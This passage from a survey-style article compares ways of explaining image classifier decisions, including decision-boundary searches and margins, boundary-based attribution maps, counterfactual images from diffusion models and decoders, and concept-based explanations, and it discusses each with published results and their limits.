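The simplest search starts with two images that the classifier labels differently. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, draw a straight line between them in pixel space. Each point on the line is a blend, $x = \lambda a + (1 - \lambda) b$, where $a$ might be a cat photograph and $b$ a dog photograph. Since the ends have different labels, the line must cross the boundary somewhere. The fast version of the search locates a crossing by repeatedly halving the segment that contains it.

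1. Blend the two images equally and classify the blend.
2. If the classifier answers "cat", let the blend replace the cat photograph. Otherwise let it replace the dog photograph.
3. Repeat until the segment is short enough or the two classes are almost tied.

Halving the segment eight times shrinks it to 1/256 of its length. Walking along the line in equal steps would take about 256 classifications to reach the same precision. The halving method needs no gradients and always succeeds with two classes. But the crossing it finds is on the line between two particular photographs, and may be far from the nearest point on the boundary. Guan and Loew say the resulting images look like mixed cat and dog photos.

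To estimate the margin, one has to look for the smallest change that flips the label. Mickisch and colleagues use DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the network as if it were linear near the current image. Let $c$ be the original class, $f_k$ the output for a rival class $k$, and $\nabla f_k$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The estimated distance to the boundary with that rival is

$$r_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|}$$

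DeepFool picks the rival with the smallest $r_k$ and moves the image by that distance in the direction $\nabla f_k - \nabla f_c$. For the linear "husky" network, one step of length 1.0 lands exactly on the boundary. A deep network is nonlinear, so one step usually misses, and DeepFool recalculates the gradients and steps again until the label changes. It returns the sum of these steps. When DeepFool fails to find a small change, Mickisch and colleagues add random noise to the image and try again.

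The result is an upper bound on the margin, because the boundary must lie between an image and any differently classified version of it. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) used DeepFool and a second search to compare how close different classes, and groups defined by sensitive attributes, are to the boundary. The aim is to find groups whose labels are easier to overturn, which average accuracy would not reveal.

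*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduced DeepDIG, which combines both kinds of search. DeepDIG is meant to produce images that lie on the boundary between two chosen classes and still resemble real ones. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it.

1. The first autoencoder learns to rebuild images of, say, automobiles so that they change as little as possible but the classifier labels them "bird".
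2. The second takes those altered images and, again with as little change as possible, brings them back to the "automobile" side.
3. DeepDIG halves the segment between the two altered versions until the probabilities of "automobile" and "bird" differ by less than 0.0001.

The first two steps matter because halving can fail when there are more than two classes. If the midpoint belongs to a third class, such as "ship", neither half is certain to contain the boundary between the original two, and the search stops. Starting from two endpoints close to the boundary makes this less likely. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, DeepDIG succeeded for 70.6 per cent of pairs with one network and 73.7 per cent with another. Halving between random training images succeeded for 12.1 and 14.0 per cent respectively. It also produced crude overlays, such as a pullover and a pair of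 trousers in the same picture. DeepDIG's images of digits and clothing looked much like real ones, but its CIFAR-10 images lost their colours.

### Describing a whole boundary

With many such points, a researcher can describe the boundary between two classes as well as its distance from one image. Karimi and colleagues connect pairs of boundary points by straight lines and count how often the label changes along each line. The label changes more often when the boundary is folded than when it is flat. For a network trained on handwritten digits, they found that the boundary between "0" and "9" was the most complex of those around "0", and the boundary between "0" and "5" was the simplest. They suggest using this kind of profile, which a heatmap of a single digit cannot provide, to decide which classes need more training data.

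It's less clear what a complex boundary implies for the quality of a model. Guan and Loew expected models with simpler boundaries to perform better on new images. Their complexity score measures how widely nearby boundary points spread over different dimensions, from 0 for points along a line to 1 for an even spread. Three networks for classifying cats and dogs fitted the prediction, with median complexity rising from 0.873 to 0.889 to 0.897 as test accuracy fell from 73.0 to 62.6 to 58.3 per cent. But Karimi and colleagues found that the network with the more complex boundary was more accurate on all three of their datasets. On clothing images, a CNN scored 0.035 for complexity and 89.1 per cent for accuracy, compared with 0.017 and 88.2 per cent for a simpler network. The two studies measure complexity differently and compare only a handful of networks, so neither settles the question.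 Guan and Loew also warn that their score isn't meaningful for a single model and can't be compared across datasets.

The other common way to describe a boundary is with two-dimensional pictures. Many of these project the whole input space onto a plane, which Paiton and colleagues point out distorts distances and can map distant images to the same point. They avoid this by plotting flat slices of the input space instead, but a slice shows only two directions out of thousands. SplineCAM computes the exact boundary within a two-dimensional slice, but *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* notes that it can't handle max-pooling, a standard operation in CNNs.

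### Heatmaps computed from the boundary

Wang and colleagues use a boundary point to compute a heatmap, though the point can also serve as the explanation itself. They call their two versions of the heatmap boundary attributions.

The plain gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel is one of the oldest kinds of attention map. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of images into many small regions and is linear within each. The gradient at a photograph describes the network only within that photograph's region. If the nearest decision boundary lies in a different region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if the photograph's region extended indefinitely. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) therefore finds the nearest boundary point and takes the gradient there.

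Wang and colleagues prove when this step is unnecessary. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the plain gradient differs from the boundary's normal by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to the boundary. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, tends to make gradients change more slowly. On ImageNet photographs, the average difference between the plain gradient and the BSM was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained this way. Smaller gradients would also reduce this difference, so the figures may overstate the improvement in direction.

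BSM uses the gradient of the winning class's score alone. With more than two classes, the exact normal to the decision boundary is the gradient of the difference between the winning score and the rival class's score. So although BSM takes its gradient at the boundary, it doesn't fully explain why the model chose husky rather than shih-tzu.

The second version builds on Integrated Gradients, which compares an image $x$ with a reference image $x'$, called the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient for each pixel along the way, and multiplies the average by how much that pixel changed:

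$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Integrated gradients usually uses a black image as its baseline. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets a value of zero even if the network relies on it, and a map for a black dog can leave out the dog. Boundary-based Integrated Gradient (BIG) uses the nearest point on the decision boundary as the baseline. The path from that point to the photograph is short and crosses only nearby regions, whereas a path from a black image crosses boundaries that may be irrelevant to the photograph.

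*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* also recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, but for a different reason. A baseline should be neutral to the network, and a point on the boundary is neutral by definition. A black image looks neutral to a person but may not be neutral to the network. The algorithm samples the boundary, then picks the most suitable sample for each input, but the experiments cover only synthetic data.

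Wang and colleagues tested their heatmaps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. The table gives the share of the map's total value that fell inside the box, and the share of values inside the box that were positive.

| Method | Ordinary network: total in box | Ordinary network: positive in box | Adversarially trained: total in box | Adversarially trained: positive in box |
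|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

BIG did better than the other methods in every comparison except the first measure for the ordinary network, where it tied with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. BSM did no better than the plain gradient, although it follows most directly from the argument about the normal. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to combine several pieces of the boundary.

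Comparing maps with boxes tests plausibility, not faithfulness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that boxes are imperfect evidence of what a network used. They also say that their analysis doesn't cover Grad-CAM or methods that perturb the image, such as RISE. The results therefore suggest that BIG locates objects better than other gradient maps do, but they don't show whether it beats Grad-CAM and RISE, the two methods that most explanation pipelines use.

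### Boundaries near real photographs

How useful a boundary explanation can be depends partly on the shape of real boundaries. According to Mickisch and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues reported in 2017 that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and curved in only a few. In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues measured the margin, or the distance from the images to the boundary, during training. It rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and shrank from then on, even while the test error was still falling. Adversarial training largely prevented this shrinkage, and on handwritten digits it nearly doubled the average margin. The 2020 paper is marked as work in progress and shows results only for small greyscale images.

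They also found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, although the network was usually highly confident about both. This is good evidence for the first half of the position, that an explanation should include the image's distance from the boundary, because a short distance could reveal a doubtful prediction even when the network is confident.

Paiton and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements so far. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from each direction to the next. The table shows the networks' accuracy after a change of a given length in the first and the tenth direction.

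| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. If a change of length 0.25 is spread evenly over them, each value changes by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A change of this length in the first direction was enough to overturn almost all of the ordinary network's correct answers, and in the tenth direction it was enough to overturn most of them.

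This weakens the second half of the position, that an explanation should give the direction of the boundary. Many unrelated directions lead to the boundary almost as quickly as the nearest one, so reporting only the nearest makes the decision appear to depend on one thing. The finding fits Wang and colleagues' result that BIG, which draws on several pieces of boundary, did better than BSM.

Knowing which class lies across the boundary is also less informative than it seems. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther from the images, but for eight of the ten classes it also made the mix of neighbouring classes more even. They interpret this more even mix as a weaker link between being close to a class and resembling it. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or accuracy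 did, although both main architectures were ResNet variants, not transformers.

Evidence on newer networks is thin. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (2026) includes ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN, tested on ImageNetV2 photographs. It examines how several geometric changes made together affect the gap between two class scores, and whether adding up their separate effects predicts the result. Predictions that took the combination into account were more accurate. In one test on 256 images, they got the sign of the gap wrong in 97 of 16,384 cases, compared with 135 for simple addition. Both error rates are below 1 per cent, so addition was a good approximation for small changes, but the difference shows that a list of separate distances, one for each kind of change, doesn't fully describe the boundary.

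### Invisible changes, hard searches and pixel distance

The most damaging objection is that the nearest boundary point is usually an adversarial example, which differs from the original image in ways a person can't see. For the ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found that the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. If a radiologist learns that a scan would become "no pneumonia" if every pixel shifted by one brightness step, they learn that the classifier is fragile, but nothing about the lungs.

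Supporters of boundary methods can reply that a hospital may well want to know how fragile a model is, which an attention map leaves out. BIG avoids displaying the noisy image by turning it into a heatmap, but the heatmap again shows only where, without the distance to the boundary or the change that crosses it. A developer could also use an adversarially trained network, for which the changes became visible at around the twentieth direction. But that means explaining a different model, which was less accurate in this experiment. Counterfactual methods instead search only among realistic images, as Chowdhury and colleagues do by working in the classifier's own feature space.

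Another serious limit is that exact margins are hard to compute. Wang and colleagues note that finding the nearest boundary of a piecewise-linear network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They run three searches and keep the closest point any of them finds in the time available. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) argues that, in principle, a search that always overestimated the distance by 10 per cent would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because users could correct the result. This works only if the error is consistent. If a search does worse on some images than on others, those images will look safer than they are, and an audit could mistake a failure of the search for a real difference between groups. Checking whether the error is consistent requires exact distances for at least some images.

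One can also enclose the boundary without locating it exactly. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) computes regions in which the predicted class is guaranteed not to change. In a toy network with three input features, two such regions covered almost the whole space, so the boundary had to lie in the narrow gap between them. No comparable result is available for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

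Even an exact margin would be hard to interpret, because straight-line distance between pixel values doesn't match how different two images look to people. Hardly anyone would notice if a sharply textured photograph moved sideways by one pixel, yet many of its pixel values would change by a large amount. Painting a small tumour out of a scan changes few values but completely alters what the scan means.

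Measuring in feature space, as in the "husky" example, doesn't solve the problem, because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying both features by 10 and dividing both weights by 10 leaves the network's score for every image unchanged. But it reduces the length of the weight vector from 5 to 0.5, so the photograph's distance from the boundary increases from 1.0 to 10. Feature-space distances can therefore rank images for one network but can't show that one network is safer than another. Measuring along changes that people recognise, such as geometric transformations, gives more meaningful units, but only for the changes that someone thought to include.

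Given these objections, the margin is most useful for comparisons within one model. It can help identify which predictions to send to a person for review, which groups of images have the most easily flipped predictions, and which pairs of classes the model separates least cleanly. For these comparisons, the pixel distance does not have to mean anything to a person, as long as the search works about equally well for every image. The margin is much less useful for explaining the prediction for one photograph to a person, who would need to see a change they could recognise.

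## The case for counterfactual images

Supporters of counterfactual images argue that the most useful explanation of a classifier's decision is a realistic picture of what would have changed it. For a scan labelled "pneumonia", this would be the same patient's scan, altered just enough for the classifier to label it "no pneumonia". A radiologist could then compare the two scans to see what differs.

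*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. It also noted that existing algorithms for generating adversarial examples could compute these explanations efficiently for image classifiers. Much of the later work tries to keep the efficient search without producing adversarial examples.

### Three terms in one objective

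Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ the class it should receive. The general objective is

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', y') + \lambda\, d(x, x') + \mu\, R(x')$$

The first term is small when the classifier assigns $x'$ to the new class. The second measures how far $x'$ is from the original, and the third is large when $x'$ doesn't look real. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between them. According to *Clarity* (2022), most methods minimise the first two terms, which leaves realism as a separate problem. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a constrained search for the closest image that flips the label and stays on the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly occur.

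Each of the three terms rules out a useless answer. Without the first, the best solution is the original image, because its distance from itself is zero. Without the second, any real image of the new class would do, but another person's healthy scan differs from the patient's in many ways unrelated to pneumonia. Without the third, the search tends to return an adversarial example, as a search for the nearest boundary point usually does.

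Suppose that closing the mouth in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes 2,400 pixel values by 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. This change has a Euclidean length of about 14.7. Shifting every value in the photograph by one brightness step, which nobody would notice, has a length of 1.5. If both changes alter the model's label, a search that minimises distance will select the invisible one. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that, for the same reason, the wrong kind of image can get a good distance score.

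Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual images from adversarial ones. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines two distinctions from the 2017 proposal: that work on adversarial examples uses the wrong distance measures, and that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images. It rejects the first because changes to only a few conspicuous pixels can still be adversarial. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) instead modifies the search for image changes by penalising directions that exploit exploding gradients, which tend to lead the search outside the set of natural images. The resulting changes tend to fall on objects.

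Realism isn't a complete safeguard either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out that a classifier can have odd local quirks even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will find them. In their example, a face is already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint combination of unrelated changes might flip the label, but a decisive change to the mouth alone would be easier to understand. They therefore prefer to change only a few meaningful features rather than make the smallest possible change.

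### Steering an image generator

The usual way to enforce realism is to let an image generator produce the counterfactual. Earlier methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a clean image $x$ becomes a noisy one by the formula

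$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.64$, for example, the image is multiplied by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. The model learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, outlined below, as "perturb-and-denoise".

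1. Add noise to the photograph up to a chosen level, which erases specific details but keeps part of the original.
2. Predict the noise with the diffusion model, then shift the prediction by the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the new class: $\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y' \mid x_t)$, where $s$ sets the strength of the steering.
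3. Remove a little of the predicted noise and repeat until the image is clean.
4. Run the classifier on the result to confirm that the label has changed.

The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the new class, and the information from the photograph that remains after noise is added keeps it close to the original.

*FiRe* (2026) credits the DiME method with introducing this kind of steering. Some later methods save computation by estimating the clean image at each step, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. Others limit edits to selected regions, but a region fixed in advance may miss evidence that becomes relevant as the image changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses masks that adapt to the classifier's gradients. These masks are closely related to attention maps, so counterfactual methods partly rely on the technique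 they are meant to improve on.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues address the quirks with a method called SCE. It trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, which emphasise broad trends over local irregularities. But it accepts an image only after the original classifier's output has changed.

Gradient-based searches remain slow because each step passes gradients back through the diffusion model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, which avoids this. A large pretrained image network turns the photograph into a vector, DiDAE moves the vector along one direction from a prepared list, and a diffusion decoder turns it back into an image. The paper reports that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times as fast as earlier leading methods.

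One of their examples also shows that images can clarify what a concept's name refers to. A classifier for freight and passenger cars relied on a direction that an automatic tool had named "tracks". The before-and-after images showed that the direction stood for a central view down a receding track rather than for rails in general.

### Reflecting features across the boundary

In Mirror-CFE, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2025, the classifier's own boundary determines where the counterfactual should lie. The method applies to networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer. The pooled values form a feature vector $z$, and in the space of such vectors the boundary between two classes is flat, however curved it may be among pixels. Its nearest point therefore takes one line of arithmetic. Let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors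 and $b$ the difference between their biases. Mirror-CFE moves the features to

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

(The paper's printed formula omits a division by $\|w\|$, so it is exact only for weight differences of length 1.) At $k = 0$ the features are unchanged, at $k = 0.5$ they lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they are the mirror image of the original across the boundary. If only the two classes are compared, their probabilities are swapped at $k = 1$.

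The first "husky" network from the previous section had features (2, 1), weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5, which gave a score of 5. At $k = 0.5$ the features become (1.4, 0.2), the boundary point in the earlier table. At $k = 1$ they become (0.8, −0.6), and the score is −5. Averages of ReLU responses can't be negative, so in a network whose feature maps come from ReLUs, no photograph would have exactly these reflected features, and a picture can only approximate them.

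A second network, the decoder, learns to turn each $z_k$ into an image while the classifier stays frozen. Its training has several goals:

- The classifier should give the new image the intended probabilities and features.
- A discriminator, like the second network in a GAN, should take the new image for real.
- Real images should come back nearly unchanged after encoding and decoding.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tried to keep the decoded image close to the original by penalising pixel differences, but the decoder learned to add invisible noise. They replaced this penalty with a "triangulation loss", which compares distances before and after decoding. If $z_k$ is twice as far from a real example of the new class as from the original, the decoded image should differ twice as much from that example as from the original photograph, give or take 20 per cent.

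For larger images, the pooled features hold too little fine detail, so Mirror-CFE's decoder also receives feature maps from the classifier's earlier layers. A mask made with CAM controls where the decoder can alter these maps. On photographs of faces, removing the mask reduced the share of images that the classifier assigned to the new class from 94 to 78 per cent and caused changes all over the picture. Because Mirror-CFE relies on CAM, it also needs global average pooling, which is rare in transformers.

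Chowdhury and colleagues tested Mirror-CFE on handwritten digits, clothing, microscope images of blood cells, and celebrity faces with closed or slightly open mouths. The table compares it with C3LT, which they considered the most sensible of five rival methods. The Mirror-CFE figures are for the first image after the label flips.

| | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
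| Classifier accuracy | 99% | 94% | 99% | 84% |
| Reached new class, C3LT | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Reached new class, Mirror-CFE | 100% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Still in new class after blurring, C3LT | 79% | 87% | 99% | 81% |
| Still in new class after blurring, Mirror-CFE | 99% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Average pixel difference, C3LT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Average pixel difference, Mirror-CFE | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

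Mirror-CFE generally reached the new class with smaller changes, although it failed more often on faces. The blurring test, which is meant to detect adversarial examples by destroying fine noise, doesn't seem reliable. Among the examples they display, Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first counterfactuals for two of three clothing pairs and for the blood cell as adversarial, yet 99 per cent of the images in both datasets kept their new label after blurring. Visible changes appeared only as the features moved further towards the full reflection, where the average pixel difference rose to 0.25 for clothing and 0.14 for blood cells.

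The full sequence from $k = 0$ to $k = 1$ can therefore be more informative than the first image past the boundary. In one case the classifier had mistaken a 4 for a 9. As the image moved back towards "4", the top of the digit bent upwards when $k$ was nearly 0.8, and the classifier's confidence in "4" rose sharply.

### What the picture of a smile adds

Suppose a classifier labels a face "smiling" and its attention map highlights the mouth. The classifier could be responding to upturned corners, visible teeth, or lipstick that it has learned to associate with smiling photographs. The same map would fit all three explanations, because these features are in the same part of the image.

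A developer can use a counterfactual image to tell these classifiers apart. If the corners of the mouth drop and the lips straighten while the rest of the face stays the same, the shape of the mouth was enough to change the decision. If the lips close over the teeth but remain curved, the teeth mattered. If only the lipstick fades, the classifier was using it as a shortcut. But if all three change at once, the image is no more specific than the attention map, because it doesn't show which change mattered. Chowdhury and colleagues tested a similar case with open and closed mouths. Mirror-CFE made small changes around the mouth and preserved the person's identity, whereas C3LT changed the mouth correctly but did not always preserve identity.

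The problem with attention maps is especially clear when a model makes a mistake, because maps for correct and incorrect predictions can look alike. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) gives an example. In one photograph, the highlighted pixels covered the bird but didn't show which features supported the correct answer, "Laysan albatross", and which supported the wrong one, "frigatebird".

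Some causes are even harder to show as a region. The counterfactuals in the table below come from Chowdhury and colleagues or from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues. The middle column gives the map one would expect, not a published result.

| Cause | Attention map | Counterfactual image |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blond hair highlighted | The same hair, darker |
| Texture | A coat, misread as a shirt, highlighted | The coat without its checked pattern |
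| Size | A blood cell highlighted | The cell with a larger or smaller nucleus |
| Global style | A diffuse or arbitrary patch | The whole image with different colours or quality |
| Something absent | No pixels to highlight | A T-shirt with long sleeves added, now a "pullover" |

Explaining the absence of a finding matters most in medicine, where a clinician may want to know why a classifier found nothing. An attention map can't highlight a tumour that the classifier didn't detect, but a counterfactual image can show how the scan would have to differ for the classifier to detect one.

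Many counterfactual methods also struggle with global causes. Bender, Kunz and colleagues note that SCE's techniques for producing sparse and varied edits work only when the features occupy separate parts of the image. Mirror-CFE and MaskDiME have a similar drawback. Their masks confine edits to a region, so they can't show that the colour of the whole image mattered.

### Does the picture explain the classifier or the generator?

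A generator learns associations from its own training data. If most blond people in its training photographs are women wearing make-up, darkening the hair may also remove the make-up and alter the face. The viewer can't tell whether the classifier relied on make-up or the generator associates it with blond hair. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe such entangled edits in some of the faster earlier methods. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object more generally that these methods explain one black box with another.

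Conversely, *Explaining in Style* (2021) warns that a GAN trained on a set of images may not learn to draw the visual features that a particular classifier uses. If a classifier detects a disease from a sign that the generator can't produce, no counterfactual from that generator will reveal the sign. The paper's method includes the classifier in the generator's training. The generator receives the classifier output that its image should produce, and training penalizes it when the classifier's output on a reconstructed image differs from the output on the original.

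Mirror-CFE goes further by using the classifier as the only encoder and checking the decoded image against the intended features. For digits, clothing and blood cells, the classifier's confidence differed from the intended value by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. The classifier therefore responds to the image as planned, but some visible changes may not have contributed to that response, and the decoder still learned from real images what a plausible image looks like. A stronger check would undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier after each. DiDAE comes closer to this by editing one component at a time. When it ranks components, it counts an edit only if the intended component moved and the real classifier changed its answer.

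Kelly and colleagues replace the generator with ReX, a tool that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient for a classification when the rest of the image is covered. ReX can also find pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, so that covering them changes the classification. To explain why a brain scan was classified as healthy, the method takes these steps.

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour", and look up the pixels that ReX found responsible for that label.
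2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either at the corresponding location or where a clinician chooses.
3. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle gradually towards those of the responsible pixels, and run the classifier after each step.
4. If the label doesn't change within a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle. Once it does change, smooth the edges.

On 560 brain images, the version with sufficient and necessary pixels changed the label in 85 per cent of cases while staying within 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The GAN also changed most labels, but each of its images was further from the original, in pixel distance, than 99 per cent of pairs of scans in the dataset were from each other. It had also converged on a narrow pattern, so its counterfactuals for different patients looked much alike. On 277 skin-lesion images,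 the new method succeeded in 67 per cent of cases within an LPIPS distance of 0.48. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often.

These results are good evidence that medical generators can alter an image far more than is needed to change the classifier's answer. But the method keeps its changes small by dropping the realism term. Kelly and colleagues defend this by distinguishing an audit of the classifier from a simulation of disease. They argue that an auditor should know if a small patch that looks nothing like a tumour makes the classifier answer "tumour". This is a fair defence for auditing, but it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know what medical difference the classifier has learned. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful and leave this to future work. The method also makes assumptions, since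 ReX normally covers pixels with zeros, which goes against the earlier advice from pathology.

Zhang and colleagues also avoid using a generator. They replace the most influential cell in the last feature map of a misclassified image with a similar cell from correctly classified images, and repeat this until the label is right. Every replacement comes from a real image, but the result is a pair of heatmaps rather than a new photograph. No method described here produces a realistic picture without a generator.

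### Same accuracy, different counterfactuals

Even a perfect counterfactual would describe one particular trained model. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They froze a pretrained encoder, which turns images into feature vectors, and trained linear classifier heads on top of it that differed only in their random starting weights. For each image, they then searched feature space for a point with a different label, limiting both the region searched and the number of steps. The table shows the largest difference between heads, in percentage points.

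| Images | Encoder | Difference in accuracy | Difference in search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | ViT | 0 | 11 |
| Digits | ResNet-50 | 1 | 12 |
| Digits | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 2 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |

Accuracy barely changed except with DINOv2, where it varied too much for a clean comparison. In the other cases, the share of images with a reachable counterfactual often changed considerably. In a test that combined film posters with plot summaries, this share varied by 59 points and accuracy by 2.

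Distance to the boundary explained much of the variation. Gemou and colleagues also measured local support, the distance from an image's features to the 20th nearest real example of the new class. Using both measures improved their predictions of where the search would succeed. They call a flip "supported" if it ends near real examples of the new class and "unsupported" if it ends where such examples are sparse. This distinction serves the same purpose in feature space as the realism term does for images.

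One response is that the heads are different models, so their counterfactuals should differ, because a faithful explanation should change when the boundary moves. But an auditor who learns from one head that a certain change would reverse a diagnosis can't assume the same holds after routine retraining, even if accuracy is identical, so the explanation has to be produced again for each version.

The experiment was limited to linear heads and to searches over feature vectors, so it produced no counterfactual images. A failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. The length of each step depends on the head's weights, so the search may have moved farther for some heads in the same number of steps. Rankings between models were broadly stable under other search settings, so step length is unlikely to explain all the differences between them.

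### More than one answer

A model can also have several valid counterfactuals for the same image. In an example from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, a classifier changed its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair became darker, but also when the person gained a beard. A user who saw only the picture with darker hair would think the classifier worked well, and would miss that it also uses beards to judge hair colour.

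The 2017 proposal recommended giving people multiple, diverse counterfactuals. SCE does this by blocking changes it has already used. If one counterfactual removes a bow tie, the next must leave the bow tie in place and change something else, such as a hat. Mirror-CFE offers a narrower kind of diversity. It can produce images at different levels of confidence, but they all lie on one line through feature space, so they show stages of a single explanation.

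Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, state the alternatives in words. Their method, DeX (Decompose and Explain), explains why a classifier considers an image private and not public. A vision-language model describes the image, and a language model reduces the description to short tags. DeX then tries every combination of up to three tags. It represents the image and the tags as vectors in a shared space, called embeddings, and subtracts the tags from the image:

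$$\hat{x} = x - e_c$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the image. To get $e_c$, DeX subtracts the embedding of a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", from the embedding of a text that names the tags, then scales the result to length 1. If the classifier labels $\hat{x}$ "public", the tags count as a counterfactual explanation. DeX finds the combinations that best balance confidence against closeness to the original, then selects three that differ in meaning. For a photograph of a driving licence, the explanations included "license, woman, issuing agency" and "driver, photo, issuing agency".

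DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4 per cent of correctly classified private images in one dataset and 92 per cent in another. An earlier method, CounTEX, reached 100 per cent on both, but often changed more than 50 concepts at once. According to an automatic tagger, 75 to 77 per cent of the tags in DeX's explanations were present in the image, compared with 35 and 15 per cent for the three strongest concepts from CounTEX.

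As a control, Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to the embeddings, making 200 attempts per image. This produced a "public" answer with at least 70 per cent confidence for 3 per cent of the images in the first dataset and 26 per cent in the second. A confident flip in the second dataset is therefore weaker evidence that the named concept caused the flip.

DeX needs no image generator, but its explanations depend on other models. In one failure, the description included six people around a table, but the language model left "people" out of the tags, so DeX couldn't test whether their presence had made the image private. Subtraction is also imprecise, since removing "baby" from an embedding also reduced its similarity to "one year old". That is reasonable, but a less obvious association would be hard to notice, because viewers can't inspect an altered embedding for unintended changes as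 they can a counterfactual image.

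## The case for concepts and example images

DeX describes in words what would have to be missing from an image for the classifier to change its answer. Concept-based explanations also use words, and sometimes example images, to identify the properties a classifier relies on. Their supporters object that attention maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, as the smile example illustrated. A map that highlights a bird's head doesn't show whether the classifier used the shape of the beak, the colour of the eye or the texture of the feathers.

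Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, attached two linear classifiers to the same frozen image network, one to distinguish cubes from balls and the other to distinguish red objects from blue ones. On pictures of a blue cube and a red ball, the two classifiers had nearly identical Grad-CAM maps, centred on the object. A developer who saw only the maps could not have told which classifier used shape and which used colour.

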